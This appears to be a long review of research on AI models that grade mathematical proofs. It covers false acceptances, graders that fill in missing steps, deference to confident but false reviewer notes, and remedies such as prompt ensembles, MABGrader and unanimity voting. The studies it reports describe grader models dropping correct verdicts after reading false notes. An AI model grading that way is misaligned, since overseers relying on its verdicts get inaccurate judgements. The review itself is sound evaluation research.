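A grader that repairs a proof by supplying the missing argument has some of the relevant skill. All readers fill in small steps, and a grader that refused to do so would reject most sound proofs. But a grader makes a mistake when it fills in a step that the solver needed to prove.

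Several studies have found graders that are generous to incomplete work. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), an automatic completeness checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed about 17 solutions. The researchers read all 17 and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 13. In 10 of those 13, the checker had passed a solution that left out an important step, though the solution's method could usually have plausibly worked if the argument had been finished. These counts don't show whether the checker filled in the missing steps itself or overlooked them. A model judge in the study by Wang and colleagues also gave credit for unfinished work, and graders in *QEDBENCH* gave high marks to proofs of false statements.

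*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests graders on students' work, describes two cases in which the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The researchers conclude that the problem was less in detecting errors than in deciding how heavily to penalise them.

### Six models and three prompts

Naik and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on both habits. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open ones: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models graded proofs from three sets of olympiad-level problems, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had already graded them. The six models graded without a reference solution or marking scheme.

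Each model graded every proof three times with each of three prompts. One prompt was open-ended, one required a strict step-by-step check, and one used a points system. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The small models were much less consistent than the frontier models, with self-consistency rates up to 25 percentage points lower.

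False acceptances account for most of the accuracy gap. On average, the small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The strict prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many sound proofs, so they may have rejected flawed proofs without finding the errors. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at the high reasoning setting.

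Naik and colleagues therefore read the explanations that graders gave for passing flawed proofs. They report that both habits were common in all the models, though they give no counts. They print two examples in which GPT-OSS-120B used the open-ended prompt:

- In one proof, the solver combined inequalities in an invalid way. The grader reproduced the faulty reasoning and approved it. With a different prompt, called Logic Chain Verifier, the same model caught the error.
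- In the other proof, the solver's case analysis was incomplete. The grader invented the missing justification, which was a core part of the argument, and passed the proof. With a prompt called Proof Repair, it identified the gap.

### Twelve ways to look for an error

To see how many errors GPT-OSS-120B could find with the right instructions, the team automated the search for prompts:

1. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench, using a correct proof and the grading guidelines. The researchers checked 15 of these descriptions.
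2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a set of grading prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the proofs with them.
3. GPT-OSS-120B, at its high reasoning setting, compared each verdict's explanation with the description of the error. Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason didn't count.
4. Claude Code kept revising the prompts, with the goal that at least one of them would reveal the error in every proof.

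The search ended with 12 prompts.

| Prompt | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Analyse the solution and point out any flaws (the open-ended prompt) |
| Strict Grader | Quote a few sentences at a time, check them, and fill in no gaps |
| Unverified Claim Hunter | Look for claims, bounds and uses of theorems that lack justification |
| Informal Argument Detector | Look for appeals to intuition and vague estimates |
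| First Error Finder | Read from the beginning and stop at the first error |
| Competition Coordinator | Accept only a proof that deserves full marks |
| Non-Sequitur Detector | Check that what follows each "therefore" really does follow |
| Logic Chain Verifier | Identify the premises of each claim and check the inference |
| Extreme Skeptic | Assume the proof is wrong until every step is convincing |
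| Proof Repair | Try to repair the proof, and fail it if it needs repairs |
| Justification Gap Finder | Look for phrases such as "one can verify" in place of an argument |
| False Lemma Verifier | Try to refute every stated lemma with a simple counterexample |

Together, the prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs, according to the paper's main account of the search. In the introduction, the number of missed errors is five, not three.

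Strict Grader is meant to suppress the grader's habit of repairing proofs, but Proof Repair uses it. The grader looks for changes that would make the proof correct and fails the original if it finds any. In the n² + n example, it can write the same argument for odd n as before, but it now fails the proof because that argument had to be added. Naik and colleagues say that this prompt fails proofs that need nontrivial fixes, but the wording they print is stricter and counts a proof as incorrect if it needs any specific change. A grader that followed this wording literally would fail a good proof over a misplaced sign.

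None of the prompts works well enough alone. Extreme Skeptic, the strictest, found the right error in only 108 of the 140 proofs. Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier gave different verdicts on 51% of the problems. Some prompts also reject many sound proofs; the worst rejected 37.3%.

### Combining the prompts

The team then searched for the set of prompts and voting rule with the best balanced accuracy. The winning set uses 12 calls to the model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised one. One of these compares what the problem requires with what the proof establishes, and another checks the conditions of every theorem. The set does not include Proof Repair. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

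The ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench to 85.2%, from 75.5% with the best of the three original prompts. The paper gives 9.1 points as the largest gain in balanced accuracy, although its own figures here differ by 9.7 points. The model's self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. All four open models improved, although the team had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B.

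Two comparisons suggest that the variety of prompts matters. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt worked only about as well as the ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times and counting votes did not match the ensemble either. A grader apparently has to make each check separately instead of working from one list.

### What the prompt search shows about skill

GPT-OSS-120B probably had the mathematical skill to catch most of the errors it missed. It passed flawed proofs with one prompt but correctly explained their errors with another. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models have much of the necessary ability but don't use it reliably.

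However, finding an error with one of 12 prompts is much easier than grading a proof. The researchers knew that all 140 proofs were flawed, so they could ignore the prompts that passed them. In ordinary use, nobody knows which of the 12 verdicts is right. The ensemble rejects a proof only if at least five calls reject it, so it still passes a proof whose error only one or two calls catch. GPT-OSS-120B passed 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench with the ensemble, while GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting passed 5% without it. The ensemble may pass more than 14% of flawed proofs it hasn't seen, because the test included proofs that the team used in the search.

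Some of the prompts also warn about specific mathematical mistakes. Non-Sequitur Detector lists several, such as concluding that p divides b because p divides a + b and a and b have no common factor. False Lemma Verifier warns about claims concerning the sizes of the pieces left when an edge is removed from a tree. These look like errors from the 140 proofs, even though Claude Code was told to keep the prompts general. A grader that finds an error after such a warning might not have known to look for it otherwise. This objection applies less to the ensemble, whose prompts are more general and also helped on other sets of proofs.

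The 12 prompts worked less well for other models. Qwen3.5-35B detected errors in 90 of the 140 proofs, and only about 85% of these matched the errors that GPT-5 Mini had described. So for nearly half of the proofs, no prompt led Qwen3.5-35B to the known error. It may have needed different prompts or lacked the skill.

The prompt search shows that the model can recognise most of these errors when its instructions direct its attention well. It doesn't show that the model passed the proofs out of deference to the solver. Whether the model is a good grader depends largely on whether knowing where to look counts as part of the skill. A human marker who could recognise an error only after someone pointed to the right kind of step would not be a good one. The work on OSVerify found the same gap in GPT-OSS-120B, which was much better at judging a proposed error than at judging a whole solution.

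### Solving first and grading second

A more direct way to test for deference is to have the grader solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 trials with GPT-4, which called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them when given an ordinary prompt. It made this mistake in 6 trials when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, with both answers in view, and in 3 when it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

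GPT-4 could work out everything in that reference alone. Since only 3 trials still failed, GPT-4 must have had the necessary skill in at least 11 of the 14 it originally got wrong. But the ordinary prompt covered helpfulness, depth and detail, with no instruction to check the calculation. GPT-4 may have failed some of the 14 because it didn't do the calculation at all.

Copying is easier to see when GPT-4 tried to solve the problem first. In one test, the problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. There are 19, from −14 to 4. One solver answered correctly, while another listed the right range but counted 20. GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem independently, but it wrote out almost the same working as the second solver, also counted 20, and marked the correct answer wrong. When given the problem on its own, it got 19, so seeing the solutions had apparently influenced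 its attempt. These tests are small and the model dates from 2023, so they don't show how often current graders do this.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Variation in Verification*, in which 15 models graded one another's solutions to 2,347 maths problems without reference answers. Graders rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was strong. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

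The team suggests that graders catch fewer errors by stronger solvers because those solvers make different kinds of errors. Weak solvers contradict themselves and make arithmetic slips. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution is tidy but wrong. A grader that follows the solver's reasoning would accept more of these solutions, but so would one that lacks the skill to find a subtle error. Qwen2.5-72B still caught fewer errors by stronger solvers when the team told it to solve each problem before grading, with the solution in view, though the instruction may have reduced the number of errors it missed.

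Solving the problem also creates a different risk, because the grader may judge the solution against its own wrong answer. In 39.1% of its false rejections on the hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own attempt at the problem. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them in the colour she moved, so the chance that the bags end up the same is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o accepted that there were six balls and two favourable choices, but it rejected the solver's answer of 1/3 and gave 1/5.

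A grading prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) does the opposite and tells the grader not to solve the problem again, except for one small derivation where necessary, and not to write a new solution when the solver's reasoning is wrong or incomplete. This should discourage the grader from repairing the proof, but it also removes the independent answer that helped GPT-4. A grader could combine the two approaches by solving the problem before it sees the solution, then judging only what the solver wrote. Its own mistakes could still mislead it, as GPT-4o's did.

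Another direct test would be to hide the solver's working while the grader checks the final answer. Mazdarani and Toxtli's study of linear equations comes close. Unusual working influenced the graders' verdicts on final answers, even though it had no bearing on whether those answers were correct. However, it made graders less likely to accept correct answers, rather than more likely to go along with the solver.

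### Earlier scores and false notes

A grader may also see information from outside the solution, such as an earlier grade or a reviewer's comment. Two recent studies measured how much this sways graders. Neither is about mathematics, so their figures may not carry over to maths grading.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. Sometimes the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score. The researchers picked this score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

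Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. In a few cases examined more closely, the value of the earlier score mattered much less than its presence, so the models may have treated it mainly as a sign that the text had failed before. The prompt also gave the attempt number, which could explain some of the effect. The team tested step-by-step reasoning and a warning to disregard the earlier score in one case, and neither reduced the effect.

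Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether graders resist such cues when they can check the facts. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software, editing files and searching the web. The graders could run code, query databases and inspect files. For each task, the team took the majority of three verdicts, then repeated the process with a note that pointed to the opposite verdict and said a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident about the result.

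False notes overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the agent after reading a false note that an expert had found the work incomplete.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models sort the overturned verdicts by cause. The panel attributed 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's to over-trust, meaning that the grader investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. These labels are model judgements, but the database example shows that a grader can have the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict.

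A note that asserted a fault changed the grader's assessment much more than one that only asked it to check for the fault, and confident wording had more effect than hesitant wording. On four of the five sets of tasks, the graders were easier to push into failing good work than into passing bad work. The exception was a set of software tasks where the agents' work often included passing tests. Deference can therefore cause false rejections as well as false acceptances.

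When the researchers added one line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, the share of correct verdicts it abandoned fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of wrong verdicts it corrected after seeing a note also fell, from 30% to 12%. This loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the grader would see, and a more general warning might work less well.

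*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) provides evidence closer to mathematics. Five models marked answers to school and university physics questions with no reference solution, a correct one or a false one. With the false solution, their average error rose to between 22% of the available marks for Gemini 3 Pro and 38% for Grok 4.1. One breakdown gives errors of about 4% to 12% with a correct solution or none, and 29% to 60% with a false one. The models marked much more accurately with no solution, so they had the skill to avoid many of the errors they made with a false one. But a grader is usually supposed to trust its reference solution, and a human marker with a faulty answer key would make many of the same mistakes.

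Systems that grade the same work repeatedly may put similar pressure on the grader. In *STAR-PólyaMath*, for example, the solver can dispute the evaluator's challenge to a step. In the student project by Patil and colleagues, an evaluator relaxed its score after repeated retries. This is the opposite of what the random earlier scores did, and a single case can't show why it happened. The solver may have improved the step, or the retries may have made the evaluator more lenient. Grading the last version again without the history would help distinguish these explanations.

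### Separating deference from lack of skill

To find out why a grader missed an error, researchers could show it the same faulty step in three ways: on its own, in the full solution with a request to check that step, and in the full solution with no hint. For the inequality problem, they would test the step on its own by asking whether there are 20 integers from −14 to 4. If the grader passes the full solution when it has no hint, its verdicts in the other two cases would suggest why.

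| Step on its own | Same step, pointed out in the full solution | Likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | It lacks the skill to judge the step |
| rejects | accepts | It goes along with the solver |
| rejects | rejects | It doesn't check the step unless asked |

The test would need an equal number of sound steps, because otherwise a grader could do well by rejecting every step pointed out to it. The grader should also get each question several times, since the small models in particular often change their verdicts. Removing the solver's explanations and leaving only the equations would show how much the prose affects the verdicts.

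Omissions need a different version of the test, because there is no faulty line to show. Before seeing the solution, the grader would list what a proof has to establish, such as the cases of even and odd n for n² + n. It would then grade one complete proof and one without the odd case. If it had listed that case and still passed the incomplete proof, the mistake would not come from failing to identify what the proof required. Its explanation might then show whether it supplied the missing argument or overlooked the gap.

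The flawed solutions should come from strong solvers, because their errors are the hardest to catch, and the graders should include current frontier models. If most missed errors fall in the bottom row of the table, graders mainly need to search more thoroughly. If most fall in the top row, new instructions are unlikely to help much unless they also supply some of the mathematics.

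## Do strict instructions, repeated votes and reference solutions help?

A remedy improves a grader only if it lowers the false acceptance rate by more than it raises the false rejection rate, which is the same as raising balanced accuracy. Lowering false acceptance alone is not enough, because a grader could halve it by randomly failing half the proofs it would have passed. If it used to accept 60% of flawed proofs and 95% of sound ones, it would now accept 30% and 47.5%. False acceptances would fall by 30 percentage points, but false rejections would rise by 47.5, so the grader would be worse than before.

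Strict wording alone can fail this test, as Naik and colleagues' strict step-by-step prompt did with GPT-5.2. Other remedies give the grader further help, such as a reference solution, a procedure for examining each step, or several attempts at the same proof.

### Reference material on solutions with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues tested how much reference material helps on Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and planted errors in most of them, each meant to lose particular points on the marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. One problem, for example, is to prove that for large enough odd n, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than a given number d. A flawed version deals correctly with the last k digits but omits the explanation of why there are no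 others, so it loses one point out of seven.

The two experts who graded the solutions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, which no model matched. The best result with a reference solution and marking scheme was 0.69, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached when the team averaged 16 of its grades. That is just below 0.70, the minimum for acceptable automated marking that the team borrowed from educational testing. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best result was 0.53, from GPT-5 mini.

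The table shows ten of the models, using each model's most frequent grade out of 16. A positive bias means generous grading.

| Grader | Kappa without material | Kappa with material | Bias without | Bias with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.42 | 0.63 | −1.35 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
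| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.13 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

The material improved agreement for six of the ten models but made nine of them more generous. GPT-5 went from about half a point too harsh to a full point too generous, even as its kappa rose. These are grades rather than pass-or-fail verdicts, so they don't give a false acceptance rate, but a grader that scores solutions a point too high on average will probably pass more flawed ones.

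Ma and colleagues found the opposite with o3, which graded less generously when given reference material. The difference may come from how the flawed solutions were made. Theirs came from models that had tried to solve the problems, while those in Trojan-Bench are altered copies of the reference solution. These copies match the reference almost everywhere, so a grader that compares the two loosely will find a close match. This makes Trojan-Bench a hard test of whether reference material helps graders, and its solutions are perhaps similar to what a student would write from a half-remembered textbook proof.

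### Why a marking scheme made some graders worse

Ospanov and colleagues looked closely at three models that they class as smaller: Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5. The most extreme case was Kimi K2.5's grading of a solution to Problem 6 that the experts had given 0. Without the material, the model listed six major faults, the first being a misunderstanding of the graph on which the whole argument depends, and its average grade was 0.69. With the material, it called the same graph "a viable reformulation" and gave the solution 7 in all 16 attempts.

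GPT-5 mini made a subtler mistake on another solution to that problem. Given the marking scheme, it correctly identified the graph as wrong and gave no points for defining it. But it gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem, a standard result, to the wrong graph, and for a later step that also relied on that graph. Its average grade was 5.62 with the material and 0.75 without it.

The team gives three reasons for this:

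- A marking scheme splits the work into separate items. The grader judges each item by itself and doesn't carry the consequences of an early error through to the later ones.
- Each item describes part of a correct proof. A flawed solution that names the right theorem at the right point looks like a match.
- A question about how many of three points the solver earned invites the grader to start from three and take a little off.

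These explanations fit the examples, which the researchers chose because the two grades were furthest apart. But the prompt with the material also asked for points item by item, while the other asked for a single grade, so the format might be to blame instead of the material. The team's other results make this less likely. The researchers also gave Kimi K2.5 a prompt that supplied the material but asked only for an overall grade, and its kappa was still just 0.26.

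### Arguing for every grade

A grader that settles on a generous grade tends to explain the errors away. MABGrader, the system that Ospanov and colleagues built to prevent this, makes the model argue for every possible grade. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem about a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play next. Here each grade is a machine:

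1. The model writes eight separate arguments, one for each grade from 0 to 7. Each argument makes the best case it can that the solution deserves that grade.
2. In a new prompt, the same model acts as a judge and rates how fair an argument is, from 1 to 5. The system converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1.
3. After rating every argument once, the system chooses which to rate again. It favours arguments with high average rewards, but gives a bonus to those it has rated less often.
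4. After 16 ratings, it returns the grade with the best-supported argument. If several are tied, the lowest grade wins.

At step 3, the system picks the grade with the highest value of

average reward + 0.25 × √(2 ln t ÷ N),

where t is the number of the current round and N is how often it has already rated that grade's argument. Suppose the argument for a 0 always gets 5 out of 5, the argument for a 6 got 4, and the rest got less. The system rates the argument for 0 three more times, by which point its bonus has shrunk enough for the argument for 6 to get a second look.

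The next table compares MABGrader with a majority vote among 16 grades produced with the ProofGrader prompt. Both methods had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
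| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The average relative gain in kappa is 26.4%, but it comes entirely from the three models that had graded too generously. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already graded slightly harshly, gained nothing. Kimi K2.5 did better without the reference material, with a kappa of 0.42, than with MABGrader.

In one case, the method helped Gemini 3 Pro grade a solution that defined the wrong graph and deserved 0. The majority vote gave it 6 because Gemini took off points for the definition but gave full credit for everything built on it. When Gemini had to argue for a 0, it wrote that a theorem applied to the wrong graph proves nothing. As judge, it rated that argument much more convincing than those for high grades.

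Part of MABGrader's gain comes from built-in strictness, because it returns the lower grade when the arguments for two grades score equally. In another solution, an index was off by one. The argument for a 7 treated this as a writing slip, and the argument for a 5 treated it as a real gap. The judge gave both arguments full marks, so MABGrader returned 5, which was the experts' grade. On solutions that deserved 0, Gemini's average error fell from 2.6 points to 0.4, but it graded some better solutions about a point too low.

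Most of the improvement comes from the arguments, and the bandit mainly reduces the number of ratings needed. Qwen3.5-27B reached a kappa of 0.56 when it rated all eight arguments five times each (40 ratings), while MABGrader reached 0.57 with 16 ratings. The team chose the 0.25 in the formula using the same 48 solutions, so the results may be slightly too good. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used for new theorems.

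Training can also correct a generous grader. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in 200 further solutions and trained two Qwen models to grade them. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode off overrated the Trojan-Bench solutions by 3.23 points, and its kappa was 0.02 when it had the reference material. Training raised that kappa to 0.35, or to 0.23 when the training set left out the problems used in the test. Without the reference material, the model barely improved. Training also helped on ProofBench, where the errors are natural and other experts marked the solutions. There the model's kappa when it had the reference material rose from 0.70 to 0.79, and its bias fell from +1.11 to +0.15.

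### Expanding each step

For a new research result there is usually no reference solution, so the grader has only the proof. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the grader write out the missing detail in every step, on the theory that a step which resists this probably hides a gap. Every step starts as "open". The grader then works through the steps one at a time:

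1. It expands the step into a longer argument that reaches the same conclusion by the same route.
2. It lists what the argument uses, in three groups: statements from the proof itself, theorems from outside it, and routine facts such as the rules of algebra.
3. For each outside theorem, it gives the exact statement, a proof or a precise source, and the reason the theorem applies here. It can search the internet for sources. The step becomes "verified" only if all of these are in order.
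4. It marks the step as "flawed" only if it can exhibit the fault, for example a false statement or an inference that doesn't follow.
5. It then investigates the suspected flaw in a separate pass. If the problem is only one of wording, the step goes back to "open".

The system accepts a proof when it has verified every step. It rejects a proof when it confirms a flaw, or after five attempts in a row without progress. The instructions also forbid the grader to verify a step by replacing the solver's argument with a different one, which should stop it from repairing a proof and then crediting the solver.

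Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a challenge of research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. A grader succeeded on an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and located the error. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
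| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex reads the whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's method, also with Codex | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and similar work, caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs when it read each proof as a whole, while Sun's method caught all 10. Sun's method failed to pass 3 valid proofs, but the whole-proof readings failed about as many, so its extra caution did not noticeably increase false rejections on this set.

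The other three methods all accepted an invalid proof by Aletheia, an AI research agent. The proof relied on a rule about how a number called the compactly supported Euler characteristic multiplies when one space covers another, as an infinite spiral ramp covers a circle. The rule doesn't hold as generally as the proof needed, though it sounds standard. Sun's method is well suited to such errors because the grader can't verify the step until it finds a source for the rule.

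The same insistence on sources explains the false rejections. One valid proof assumed, as specialists in that area do, that a certain group was linear. The grader relied only on the general definition, which doesn't guarantee linearity, so it did not verify the step. When Sun supplied a reference solution, the grader accepted the proof. The other two valid proofs it rejected relied on a similar convention, that certain matrices have no zeros on the diagonal.

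Twenty-one proofs are too few to rank the methods with any confidence. A grader that missed one invalid proof in five would still catch ten in a row about 11% of the time, and repeating the test on the same proofs doesn't make the sample larger. The simpler sentence-by-sentence method got the same total, so most of the benefit may come from reading in small pieces. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a short prompt that told it to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned about these proofs from public discussions, but the result could also mean that a strong model doesn't need an elaborate procedure.

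### What a vote can do

Asking the same grader several times is the simplest remedy, and its effect depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose each pass independently accepts 60% of flawed proofs and 95% of sound ones. The chance that eight passes all accept a flawed proof is 0.6⁸, or about 2%. For a sound proof, it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The table gives the same calculation for other ways of combining the verdicts.

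| A proof passes if | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| one pass accepts it | 60% | 95% |
| at least 4 of 7 accept it | 71% | nearly 100% |
| at least 3 of 4 accept it | 48% | 99% |
| all 4 accept it | 13% | 81% |
| at least 7 of 8 accept it | 11% | 94% |
| all 8 accept it | 2% | 66% |

Majority voting makes this grader worse at catching flaws because it amplifies the more common verdict, and this grader accepts a flawed proof more often than not. A similar effect may explain why voting made one model much less accurate on final answers in the study of linear equations.

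Accepting a proof only when every grading pass accepts it meets the criterion set at the start, because false acceptance falls by 58 points and false rejection rises by only 29. *AdvancedMathBench* uses this rule with eight passes. But allowing one dissent gives up very little, since it keeps nearly all the sound proofs and still rejects about nine in ten flawed ones.

A three-of-four rule looks weak in the table because the grader there is weak. If each grading pass accepted only 20% of flawed proofs and 90% of sound ones, the same rule would improve both figures, to about 3% and 95%. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, uses the rule in conditions closer to these. The grader sees the published proof, and a solver's proof passes if at least three out of four calls to a cheap model, Gemini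 3.1 Flash, accept it.

On 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs that experts had judged, this grader was right more than 90% of the time. Paparas and colleagues don't report false acceptances and false rejections separately, but the grader made fewer than ten mistakes in total, so it must have accepted fewer than 20% of the incorrect proofs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the automatic search that improved the prompt for this task used these proofs, so the reported accuracy may be too high. It also doesn't compare the voting rule with others, or the grader with one that lacks the published proof.

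### Rejecting a proof after one objection

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* tests unanimity under another name. In pessimistic verification, a proof fails as soon as any pass finds an error. The paper compares three versions:

- The simple version reads the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version splits the proof into short chunks and has a separate pass examine each one, with the whole proof in view.
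- The progressive version reads the whole proof once, then examines each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it wastes little effort on proofs with obvious faults.

The progressive version was generally the most accurate for the computation it used. With three rounds, it uses at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 passes. GPT-5 mini graded the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench this way, and only proofs that human experts had given full marks counted as sound. Compared with a single ordinary pass, false rejections rose from 8.3% to 15.0%, while false acceptances fell from about 34% (calculated from the published Balanced F1) to 18.4%. The remedy helped, because false acceptances fell by more than twice as many percentage points as false rejections rose.

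Majority voting, by contrast, hardly changed the results however many passes the team used, probably because a grader that misses a flaw once usually misses it again. Suppose it notices a flaw in one pass out of five. With eight independent passes, a majority vote would reject the proof only about 1% of the time, even though the grader would notice the flaw at least once about 83% of the time.

Under this rule, a single false alarm is enough to reject a proof, so the quality of the objections matters a great deal. The researchers read some of the cases where progressive verification rejected a proof that the benchmark listed as sound.

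| Grader | Cases read | Nonsense | Minor error | Real critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

On this reading, half of GPT-5 mini's apparent false rejections were correct because the human markers had missed errors. If the 20 cases are typical, its actual false rejection rate is nearer 8% than 15%. However, the researchers were judging their own method, and nobody outside the team appears to have checked their verdicts. Judging by the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, more passes with a weak grader mostly add chances to reject a sound proof for no good reason.

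### Why passes that share mistakes gain less

The figure of 2% for eight passes assumes that every flawed proof has the same 60% chance of getting through each time, but some flaws are harder to notice than others. Suppose instead that the grader never notices the flaw in half of the flawed proofs, and that each of the others has a 20% chance of getting through a pass. A single pass still accepts 60% of the flawed proofs on average, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%. Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof lowers this only to about 50%, because the repeated passes catch nearly all the flaws the grader can notice but still miss the rest.

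The results for GPT-5 mini suggest that repeated passes over a proof are far from independent. If seven readings like its ordinary one were independent, all seven would accept about 0.05% of flawed proofs and 55% of sound ones. The progressive version accepted 18.4% of flawed proofs and 85% of sound ones. The comparison is rough, because most of the progressive version's passes concentrate on part of a proof and some proofs need fewer than seven passes. Still, both figures suggest that because passes tend to reach the same verdict, repeating them catches fewer flawed proofs than independent passes would, but also rejects fewer sound ones.

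In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's repeated grades varied even less. It gave the same grade all 16 times to 38 of the solutions, and its kappa was 0.45 whether the team used one grade or the most frequent of the 16. The team had set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to only 0.1, and a higher setting would probably have produced more disagreement. But more variety wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Gemini's main problem was a consistent tendency to grade too generously.

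Agreement among repeated verdicts is especially weak evidence when a model grades its own work. In the study by Paparas and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of the cases where it accepted its own proof, so requiring unanimity would have changed very few of those acceptances. Criticism from a different model separated correct from incorrect proofs well, with scores of 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

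Extra grading passes help more if they differ in some useful way. A system can use another model, direct each pass to a different part of the proof, or make the grader defend a grade it wouldn't have chosen. It can also change the instructions from pass to pass, as Naik and colleagues did in their 12-call ensemble.

### Matching the remedy to the use

Whether a stricter grader is worth having depends on how many of the proofs are flawed. With GPT-5 mini, progressive verification prevented about 15.5 false acceptances for every 100 flawed proofs and added 6.7 false rejections for every 100 sound ones. If f is the share of proofs that are flawed and both mistakes are equally costly, it reduces the total cost when

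15.5f > 6.7(1 − f),

which means when f is more than about 30%. If a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection, the break-even point falls to about 4%.

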